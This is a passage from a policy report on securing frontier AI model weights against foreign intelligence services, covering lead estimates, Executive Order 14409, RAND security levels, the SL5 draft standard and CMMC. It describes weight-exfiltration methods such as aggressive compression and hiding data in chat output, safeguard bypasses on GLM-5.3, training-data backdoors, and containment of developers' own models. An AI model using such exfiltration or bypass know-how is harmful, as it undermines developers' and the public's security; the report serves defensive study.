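| 27 November | Ahmed | Chinese models, possible future gap | Up to 9 months |

CAISI's July figures in the table are the time between the release of GLM-5.2 and the releases of the American models it resembled. AISI based its range on a similar comparison, in which GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old Claude model on short tasks but only a seven-month-old one on long attacks against simulated networks.

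Bloomberg's 3% gap is the hardest figure to use, because models with similar scores can differ greatly in what they can do. The gap is between DeepSeek's model, which scored 81.1, and Anthropic's best, which scored 83.4. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

Sources also disagree about whether the gap is widening. CAISI's chart in May showed that it was, while an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis showed it holding steady. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted the difference and suggested that CAISI might have a political agenda, but the choice of tests could explain the difference just as well. Michael also told senators in May that the lead had grown by a few months, but he was citing the Commerce Department's evaluation, so his statement isn't independent evidence.

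Overall, the evidence fits a lead of six to eight months fairly well, and a shorter lead in cyber skills, perhaps four to seven months. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity, which agrees with the cyber estimates.

Models only a few months apart can still differ greatly in practice. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Moonshot's model on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best models could run code of their choice on the target, the most serious outcome, for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 could not do so for any. Kimi K3 did complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts, so it was already dangerous to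 organisations with poor security.

Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none of them had a clear answer. For cyber skills, one sensible test is what defenders can do during the lead. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations at first, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 came out. Someone who stole the model in April could have looked for the same flaws before anyone fixed them.

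### Executive Order 14409

The government has its own procedure for identifying unusually capable models, which President Trump established on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for models' cyber abilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, in consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.

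Developers take part voluntarily. A company can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). The order rules out using any of this as the basis for a compulsory licence.

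The agencies finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. But the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*), and it was still unpublished in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that a secret benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. But she objects that outside researchers can't know where the threshold lies or whether the NSA applies it consistently, and that Congress has no right to an unclassified summary.

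The designation would give the Governing Council a useful first list, but it covers only cyber abilities. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify. The order also doesn't tie the designation to what adversaries already have, so a model could remain covered after a Chinese company had published one just as good.

The order also doesn't require a developer to protect a covered model any better. Its security conditions apply to the access the developer gives the government. Those conditions are needed because a government collection of sensitive details about many companies' models would attract attackers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns. The 30 days are also timed for checking a model before its release, but a thief can take the weights as soon as they exist.

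### Developers' thresholds and limits on computing power

Developers also set their own thresholds. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A developer has the model first, so it can apply a threshold before any official can, and the threshold can cover dangers other than hacking. But the developer also writes the threshold and judges whether its model has crossed it. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so an unfavorable result could have cost them money.

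A fixed threshold for training computation leaves less room for judgment. President Biden's order of October 2023, which Trump rescinded in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials can apply such a threshold before anyone tests the model, but it goes out of date as methods improve. According to the figure RAND cites, the computation needed to match a given model halved every eight months in the years up to 2023. If that rate had held for three more years, developers could have matched a 10²⁶-operation model with about 1/23 of the computation (2^(36/8) ≈ 23), or roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

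Further training can also change a model's abilities without an expensive new pre-training run. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 but gave it longer and more varied training, according to CNA. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, less than half the score Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3. A computation threshold is a reasonable way to choose which models to test first, but models below it could still be dangerous.

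### When a finding matters more than the model

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They had told the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

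Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other improved on earlier attacks against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little risk. The December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now. A list of sensitive models would not capture that difference, which is in what the researchers found.

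A finding can also be much easier to steal and use than a model. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack, like the one on a weaker version of HAWK, runs in a few hours. Anyone who receives or steals the code can run it and see that it recovers secret keys. A subtle improvement like the AES result is harder to check, because even with a computer-verified proof, an expert has to make sure that the theorem states the right thing.

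Someone who stole the December findings might still need a lot of computing power to exploit them. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. That would make the findings more useful to a major state than to a criminal group.

The findings will lose much of their value once vulnerable systems have switched to the new standards or an adversary discovers the same weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, but many other organisations will probably take longer. The companies also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, secrecy can only give defenders more time, but that is still a good reason to guard the findings closely until the important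 systems have switched.

The council should therefore assess important findings separately from the models that produced them. A rival's model may be nearly as good and still not have found the same weakness, perhaps because nobody asked it the right question or let it run long enough. Under section 225, the council could identify a code-breaking method as a risk, but it would not have to develop strategies to protect it.

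### Keeping the list current

Any list of sensitive models will go out of date quickly. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July, but by mid-September it had dropped to ninth behind newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The leading Chinese model has also changed often. In November 2025 CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release. DeepSeek V4 Pro had overtaken it by May, and in July Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model in cyber tests.

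The case for protecting a model can weaken once anyone can download a comparable one, as happened with Mythos Preview. In April 2026, an adversary could have gained a great deal by stealing it. By the end of September, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues considered similarly strong at building complete cyberattacks. Using simple techniques, they got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests. Mythos Preview might still have been better at other things, but adversaries had little reason left to steal it for its hacking skills.

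The Governing Council is required to meet only twice a year, so it could leave a model on the list for months after an adversary had matched it. It could instead review an entry whenever something important changes, such as the release of a strong open-weight model, a major round of further training or an improvement in China's supply of chips. Taking a model off the list should not mean relaxing security at the company that made it, because the model's successor is probably on the same network.

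Putting too many models on the list has drawbacks. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. That order restricted customers and did not secure the weights, but officials with a long list might be tempted to restrict access to every model on it. A long list would also spread the department's few skilled testers across models that hardly matter, and could keep useful tools from the people who fix software.

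Leaving out a model that matters could be worse, because nobody can recover stolen weights. Protection is worth paying for when

reduction in the chance of theft × loss from a theft > cost of protection.

Suppose that spending $150 million would cut the chance of theft from 20% to 5%. The spending would be worthwhile if a theft would cause a loss of more than $1 billion. The council won't know these numbers precisely. But it has good reason to list doubtful models, provided that each entry expires unless the council renews it, because it can remove an unnecessary entry later but can't undo a theft.

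## What would it take to protect a developer from a foreign intelligence service?

Good commercial security can keep out most criminals, but stopping a foreign intelligence service takes much more, including specially built data centres, better chips and government help. In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet protect a frontier model from a leading cyber power's top-priority operations. Security engineers from several developers have since helped to draft a standard for achieving that protection by 2028 or 2029.

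### RAND's five security levels

RAND pairs each attacker class with a security level of the same number, so a developer at SL3 should be able to stop attackers up to OC3. RAND lists the minimum protections its experts thought necessary for each level. Every level includes all the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, regular updates, ordinary commercial security products |
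| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, encryption whenever they move, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access, restricted software for using the weights, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, weights encrypted in use, isolated storage, four independent layers |
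| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by leading cyber powers | Completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. From SL3 up, the defender must assume that the attacker already has some access or knows of a flaw that nobody else has found. Independent layers help because an attacker who gets through one still faces the next. If an attacker had a 50% chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them would be 25% with two layers, 6% with four and 0.4% with eight. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator's password opens all eight, an attacker needs only that password to get through them all.

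At SL4 the developer builds the important rules into hardware at the most sensitive points instead of trusting software. An intruder who controls a server can switch off a program that blocks large transfers, but can't speed up a device that is physically unable to send data quickly. At SL5 security takes priority over keeping the service running. If a critical system on the isolated network fails, engineers are not allowed to plug in an outside device to repair it.

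RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed much more about the levels meant to defend against states. Some thought the SL3 protections would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND therefore offers its lists as a rough guide, not a compliance scheme. A developer also can't make up for weak security in one place with strong security in another. If it guards its main servers very well but leaves a second copy of the weights on a poorly protected research system, a thief will take that copy.

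### The draft SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's highest security level, SL5, into a workable design. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first draft, came out in March 2026. About 100 specialists work on the technical details, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding they need it, so the draft concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and trained staff.

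The design has two zones, one inside the other. Researchers write code and run experiments in the outer zone, a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside system. The inner zone consists of "weight enclaves", the only places that hold the protected weights. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed.

Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company that uses its best models internally to automate AI research. Such a company can disconnect the network completely because no customers use it. To sell access to the same model, it would have to let customers' requests reach the weights, and RAND said that doing this at SL5 would need more research. SL5 could therefore protect an unreleased model much sooner than a popular commercial one.

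The draft also includes measures against sabotage, since a spy who can change a model may not need to steal it. *AI Integrity* (2026), a proposal on hidden backdoors in AI models, recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and CAISI write three levels of voluntary security standards for developers, the top two of which would correspond to SL4 and SL5.

### Fewer copies, narrower access and two-person approval

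Each copy of the weights gives attackers another target. A developer needs many copies to serve its customers, but it can keep them all on a limited number of monitored servers and delete the ones it no longer uses. RAND considers this a precondition for many other protections, because a company can't guard a copy it has lost track of.

A hardened interface is software that lets staff send the model a question and get an answer, but has no command for copying the weights. It contains as little code as possible, which leaves fewer flaws to exploit. Researchers who retrain a model or study its inner workings need more access than this. Under the SL5 draft, they would submit code for testing and signing before it ran in the enclave, so they could no longer try out ideas directly on the weights.

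Experts disagreed sharply over how many people should have access to the weights. Some told RAND that the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggested that better interfaces would ease the conflict by letting more people use the model without being able to take its weights.

Under two-person approval, no one person can export the weights or change the keys that protect them. The developer can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither half works without the other. A foreign service would then have to recruit two people, or recruit one and trick the other into approving a harmful request. Rotating the approvers makes it harder for two dishonest employees to collude.

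### Limiting how much data can leave

The size of the weights helps the defender. A one-terabyte file takes about 2.2 hours to copy out over a one-gigabit-per-second link. If no more than one gigabyte a day can leave unnoticed, the same theft takes 1,000 days, and by then the model would probably be several generations old.

A limit like this works against any theft over the network, however the thief got in. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. The SL5 draft would enforce the limit in hardware at the edge of each enclave, so it would hold even if an intruder controlled every computer inside. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) proposed similar limits on groups of AI chips to check compliance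 with treaties, and thought these would need only minor changes to existing equipment.

Compression could shorten the 1,000 days considerably. A thief doesn't need an exact copy, or even one that works immediately, because further training can repair the damage compression causes. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested compression on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. They divided the weights into groups, replaced each group with the closest match from a short list of patterns, and then compressed the remaining errors in the same way. This reduced each weight from 16 bits to about 1.15.

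After retraining on about 0.01% as much text as the original model was trained on, the copy scored 54.9% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 56.5% for the original. A model with random weights did no better than guessing after the same retraining, so the copy's ability came from the stolen weights. Brown and colleagues describe the result as 16-fold compression (16 ÷ 1.15 is closer to 14).

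The score of a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, fell much more, from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, though the researchers gave it only a twentieth as much retraining. Their higher estimates, which reach 100-fold compression or more, are extrapolations. They found that a 70-billion-parameter model's weights could shrink a great deal with little numerical error, but they didn't test how well the compressed model worked. Frontier models are far larger than any of these.

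The next table applies these ratios to the one-terabyte file. If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing the theft each day, a thief who needs T days has a (1 − p)^T chance of finishing. Brown and colleagues assumed p was 0.1%, and the last column shows the effect of monitoring that is ten times better.

| Compression | Days needed at 1 GB a day | Chance of success if p = 0.1% | Chance of success if p = 1% |
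|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 16-fold | 62.5 | 94% | 53% |
| 100-fold | 10 | 99% | 90% |

With weak monitoring, even the 1,000-day theft succeeds more than a third of the time. If the American lead is six to eight months, a thief who finishes in two months still gets a more advanced model than China could build itself.

### Hiding the weights in ordinary traffic

A popular service sends out far more than one gigabyte a day. Brown and colleagues imagine a service with 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text. That adds up to three terabytes a day, or three times the size of the weight file. The developer can't limit outgoing data to less than this without cutting off customers, so a thief can try to hide the weights in the answers.

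In their example, the attacker controls 200,000 accounts and disguises stolen data as a tenth of the text those accounts receive. The attacker gets 0.6 gigabytes a day this way, close to the one gigabyte assumed earlier. If each account also receives one image a day, the total rises to about 31 gigabytes a day, and the attacker could take the whole uncompressed file in 33 days. A developer can reduce this risk by producing images, sound and video on separate servers, so that only text leaves the machines that hold the language model.

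The developer can also compress the text before it leaves the protected area and restore it outside. Rinberg and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, found that AI models' answers are much easier to compress than their weights. They used a language model tuned to the topic to compress chat text to about 9% of its original size without losing a word, compared with 77% for gzip, a common compression program. But even a tenfold reduction would leave 300 gigabytes a day in the example of 100 million users.

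Rinberg and colleagues also tested a more drastic method, in which a strong model only answers yes-or-no questions from a weaker one, so ten answers carry just ten bits. On easier tests, with ten answers, the weaker model solved 23 to 72% of the problems that it had failed but the strong model could solve. On harder tests, it solved 7 to 38%. But much of the improvement came from the weaker model checking its own work. On one very difficult exam, it solved 7.9% of such problems with the strong model's help and 6.5% when it answered its own questions. The strong model could also see the correct answers, which it couldn't in normal use. The method is still a long way from replacing an ordinary chat service.

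Another defence is to check the model's outputs for signs of hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) presents a proof that, under certain assumptions about trust and cryptography, such a check either detects the theft or limits how fast data can leave.

RAND's experts argued heatedly over limits on how much data a system can output. Some thought these limits extremely useful and barely disruptive to legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both views may be right for different systems. A limit could protect an internal research model very well, because little data needs to leave it, but would do much less for a public service with millions of users.

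An output limit also doesn't stop a person from walking out with a pocket-sized drive that holds a terabyte. The SL5 draft even requires enclaves at different sites to exchange large amounts of data on physically transported encrypted drives. This rule could make it impossible to train one model across several sites at once, a serious drawback for a developer that relies on doing so. The limit doesn't protect algorithmic secrets either, because tens of thousands of lines of code take up only a few megabytes, a tiny fraction of one day's allowance.

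If a thief copies the weights, a hidden mark in them could help investigators work out when and where it happened. Brown and colleagues added a mark to one layer of a small model in a tenth of a second, and it survived further training. They didn't test whether a thief could remove it deliberately.

### Chips that keep the weights encrypted

Ordinary encryption protects a model's weights in storage or on their way between machines, but a chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them. Someone who controls the server may then be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The weights arrive encrypted, and the AI chip receives the key only after proving its identity and showing that it is running approved software. It then decrypts the weights in a protected area that the rest of the server can't read, and encrypts the results before they leave.

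RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was a good next step, though it wasn't ready for production use in 2024. Two years later, the experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked it the fourth most important priority in AI security, and ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for holding weights eighth.

Current chips don't meet SL5's requirements. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the server's main processor for some protection, and commercial designs aren't built to withstand physical attacks. An intelligence service might well open up a chip or probe its connections. An attacker could also combine several permitted operations in a way that leaks data, and current chips have no mechanism to stop this. Manufacturers have to build in the missing features before production, so developers need to ask for them years in advance.

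### Suppliers, staff and buildings

A backdoor added at the factory could defeat every other protection in a chip. The SL5 draft asks developers to keep a ranked inventory of their suppliers, impose the same security terms on subcontractors, and inspect important parts with X-rays and electrical tests. Each link between sites would have two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the traffic. Developers can't mix manufacturers this way for every part, because few companies make advanced AI chips.

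Training data and software can carry attacks too, such as text designed to plant a backdoor in a model. Under the draft, developers would hold everything from outside in a separate area until automated tools had screened it and people had checked any doubtful cases. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available tools can't reliably catch a sophisticated attacker's work.

The draft sets out five levels of vetting for staff. Everyone fills in a form modelled on the government's security clearance form, and the top two levels add interviews with the employee and references. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. People in sensitive jobs must also report foreign contacts and travel, and those closest to the weights accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the company.

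A company cannot do all of this alone. It has no access to classified files, so it could unknowingly hire someone whom an intelligence agency already suspects. Privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor employees, and the draft does not settle how to screen foreign citizens. Nevo suggests in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that Congress may need to change employment law for these jobs, and cites the screening rules for nuclear power as a precedent.

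The buildings would follow the rules for rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. These rooms have soundproofed walls, normally no windows, and double doors that stop a second person from slipping in behind the first. Nobody may bring in a phone, camera or microphone, and at least two people with the highest level of vetting must be present at all times. The racks that hold the weights would have shielding that cuts the signals from their equipment by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power.

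Nevo puts the cost of full-scale SL5 data centres at tens of billions of dollars. He gives no breakdown, but the figure appears to cover the whole facility rather than just its security. A developer already planning to build a large data centre would pay only the extra cost of building it to SL5.

### What the developers have promised

As far as their published plans show, none of the leading developers has committed to stopping a determined state in the near future. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a standard, first applied to Claude Opus 4, that was partly meant to make the weights harder to steal. The standard covered theft by criminal groups and most insiders, but not by state programmes that target the company specifically or by the most sophisticated insiders.

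Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. The current version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates the company's recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans, which are in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" that includes security. In April Anthropic announced that it had met one of the roadmap's goals by launching some ambitious research projects, which is progress but doesn't yet protect anything, and it replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

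In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI judged that being honest about constraints was better than retaining commitments Anthropic would not follow, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and saw almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties safeguards to how dangerous a model is. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Nevo objected that the 2025 version committed OpenAI to no concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that could significantly increase the risk of biological or chemical terrorism. In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company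 meets Californian and European law, including a European requirement for "adequate" cybersecurity, which could mean almost any of RAND's security levels.

OpenAI has also acted on its framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which the company published in August 2026, describes work to strengthen monitoring and containment after early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run during this work, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The work was partly a response to the Hugging Face break-in and was largely about controlling OpenAI's own models. Some of it should also help against spies because, as Thiergart and colleagues note, the defences against the two threats overlap substantially.

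The other three companies' 2025 plans were also modest, though they may have changed since:

- **Google DeepMind** planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, according to Nevo. SL2 isn't designed to stop criminal syndicates, insiders or states.
- **Meta** promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, and named no class of attacker.
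- **xAI** aimed to stop a motivated attacker who was not working for a state, which leaves out foreign intelligence services.

### How much the promises are worth

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' safety policies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores cover risk management as a whole, so they are a poor guide to which company has the best security.

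The reviewers also found that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" made it hard to tell whether a company had kept its word. Some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why.

Stelling and colleagues graded companies' written policies, and a company's actual defences could be better or worse than its policy. It might require two-person approval on its main servers but forget about an old research copy, or it might keep strong protections secret to avoid helping attackers. Belfield (2024) stated in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company then met SL3, but gave no evidence. Developers have probably improved their security since, but outsiders can't tell by how much without testing it.

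### What developers can do now and what needs the government

| Measure | Availability | Main cost or obstacle | Useful government help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies, narrow interfaces, two-person approval | Now | Slower work for researchers | Little needed |
| Limits on outgoing data | Now for internal models | Large public services send out too much | Little needed |
| Confidential computing | Partly now; years for chips that can withstand states | Chip design | Anti-tamper technology |
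| Supply-chain checks | Basic checks now | Few chip makers; hidden changes are hard to find | Trusted chip factories, intelligence about suppliers |
| Staff vetting | Basic checks now | Privacy law, slower hiring | Clearances, new legal powers |
| Isolated, shielded data centres | 2028 or 2029 at the earliest | Tens of billions of dollars | Money, building standards, better encryption devices |

The government can offer some protections that developers can't buy commercially. It can warn a developer that a foreign service is targeting a particular employee or supplier, but the developer needs staff with security clearances to receive the details. The NSA certifies encryption devices to a higher standard than the commercial ones in the SL5 draft, but only government bodies and their contractors can get them. The government's programme of trusted chip factories has the same restriction, so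 a developer that sells nothing to the government would need a special arrangement.

Nevo argues that developers will spend too little on security on their own. A company bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or sabotages its model, and one that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't. He proposes that the Defense Department or the Energy Department first build small, highly secure data centres that can run models but not train them. Engineers could use them to test the design, and in an emergency they could house a model found to be dangerous only after it was trained.

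That work would have to begin before anyone knew which model needed protection. The SL5 Task Force is already building mock data centres with frontier developers, according to a staff profile published by MATS, a research training programme. But its goal of reaching SL5 within six months depends on the buildings, chips and vetted staff already being in place. A developer that started only after training a model valuable enough to justify an OC5 operation would leave it exposed for years.

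## How could the department test whether a developer is secure?

The department would have to check a developer's defences itself, because a published security plan can't show whether they work. It could have the developer's managers sign a statement about the defences, send inspectors to check them against a list of requirements, or pay people to try to steal the model's weights. These methods catch different weaknesses, so a serious evaluation would use several.

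| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | Which protections managers believe they have | Anything they don't know or won't admit |
| Certification | Whether the required controls existed on the day of the inspection | Weaknesses that aren't on the list, and later changes |
| Facility clearance and ownership review | Foreign investors, directors and lenders who could influence the company | Hackers, and networks that hold nothing classified |
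| Red-team exercise | Working routes to the weights, and whether defenders notice an attack | Routes the team didn't try, and attackers with better tools |
| Counterintelligence review | Suspected agents, targeted employees and risky suppliers | Anyone the intelligence agencies haven't noticed |
| Continuous monitoring | New weaknesses and odd behaviour between inspections | Anything the sensors can't see, such as conversations |
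| Incident reports | How real attacks succeeded or failed | Thefts that the company never discovered |

### Taking the company's word

Self-attestation costs the government very little, because the company assesses itself and a senior manager signs the result. The main deterrent to lying is the False Claims Act, which makes a company liable for three times the government's losses if it knowingly or recklessly makes a false statement to get paid. Employees who expose a false statement can receive a share of the money recovered, as Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) explains.

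In November 2026 two related contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million to settle such a case. The Justice Department alleged that from January 2018 to October 2024 they billed the government while knowing they didn't meet its cybersecurity rules, according to The Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). The Justice Department alleged missing security plans, missing controls and inaccurate assessments, but no break-in. The settlement followed a whistleblower's lawsuit and was the largest of its kind so far, according to Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026). If the allegations are true, the government relied on false assurances for more than six years.

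Even honest managers can misjudge their own security. The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits CMMC's private assessors, admitted that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the outside assessment that followed. It blamed a conflict of interest, since the staff who report a weakness to their bosses are often responsible for it. The admission helps the Cyber AB argue for outside assessors, but the same conflict would exist at an AI developer.

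A developer that sells the government nothing has no claim for payment to falsify, so it wouldn't face this penalty.

### How CMMC works

The department created CMMC in 2020 to replace some of this trust with inspections. The scheme protects two kinds of government information. Federal contract information is non-public material that the government gives a company, or that the company produces for the government, under a contract. Controlled unclassified information (CUI), such as some engineering drawings, is more sensitive and needs special handling under a law or policy.

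The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes CMMC's three levels in *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). The last column shows what remained after the department suspended part of the scheme in July 2026.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Assessor under the full scheme | After July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 basic rules from federal contracting regulations | The company, every year | In force |
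| 2 | CUI | 110 from NIST Special Publication 800-171, Revision 2 | The company or, for defence-related CUI, an accredited private firm, every three years | Self-assessment only |
| 3 | Critical CUI | The same 110, plus 24 of the 35 in NIST Special Publication 800-172 | The department's own assessment centre, every three years | Suspended |

The 110 requirements are mostly ordinary good practice. They cover logins, access rights, activity logs, removable drives, software updates and intrusion response. Special Publication 800-172 adds defences against advanced persistent threats, which are skilled attackers, often working for states, who can stay hidden in a network for months.

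A company that meets all 110 requirements scores 110, and one that meets none scores −203, according to Mondaq's *CMMC and the Future of Cybersecurity in the Defense Industrial Base*. The range is wide because a company loses several points for missing an important requirement. At Level 2, a company can pass with some gaps if it closes them within 180 days, according to the Department of War.

The first phase began on 10 November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. A second phase, due a year later, would have made outside assessment a normal condition of contracts that involve defence-related CUI. On 13 July 2026 the department suspended it and set up a task force to reform the scheme. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed prohibitive costs for small businesses, according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*.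 The department had estimated that an assessment would cost $4,042 to $117,768, depending on the type. The head of a five-person firm told Congress that preparation, an outside assessor and any fixes would cost his company almost $200,000.

The task force had 60 days to finish its review, and the department received more than 1,100 responses from industry. By late October the task force had outlined some short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). A witness said at a House hearing on 18 November that the task force had concluded, among other things, that clearer marking of CUI would do most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. The pause was still in force then, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, and under a memo of 3 September contracting officers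 had to remove requirements for outside assessments.

Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements, report cyber incidents within 72 hours and confirm their compliance every year. The department will also inspect selected companies against a list of ten basic standards, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026). But for most contractors, the department again has little evidence beyond the company's own claims.

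### Why CMMC fits model weights poorly

The biggest problem is that the definition of controlled unclassified information (CUI) excludes information a company keeps on its own systems, unless the information came from the government or the company holds it on the government's behalf. If a developer trains a model with its own money and data for its own customers, the weights therefore probably contain no CUI. They might if the developer trained the model on sensitive government data or built it under a defence contract.

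Companies can also keep CUI on a small, separate network so they don't have to secure all their systems to the same standard. The Cyber AB did this to pass its own assessment. A developer could do the same with its defense paperwork and earn a perfect score while its model weights sat on another network that no assessor had examined.

Even on the right network, the requirements would leave gaps. They are meant to keep documents confidential, and none of the basic 110 requires a developer to cap the total amount of data that can leave, protect weights while a chip is calculating with them, or build an interface that can't copy the weights. The department also still uses Revision 2, which NIST wrote in 2020 and replaced in May 2024.

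Congress wants the department to build on CMMC anyway. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) describes the security framework in section 1513 as an extension of the scheme. That section solves part of the problem because it covers the weights of any AI the department acquires, whoever created them. An AI extension would still have to add several things to the list of requirements:

- an inventory of every copy of the weights, including backups and copies held by cloud hosts and customers
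- two-person approval for exports, and interfaces that can't copy the weights
- hardware limits on outgoing data
- protection for weights in use
- rules for discussing and recording algorithmic secrets
- checks for tampering

Tampering belongs on the list because a hostile insider could poison the training data, as Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act with High Potential* (2025) points out. The department would also have to include attack tests in the assessment, since an inspector who only reads policies and settings may not notice that two harmless-looking permissions together let an attacker reach the weights.

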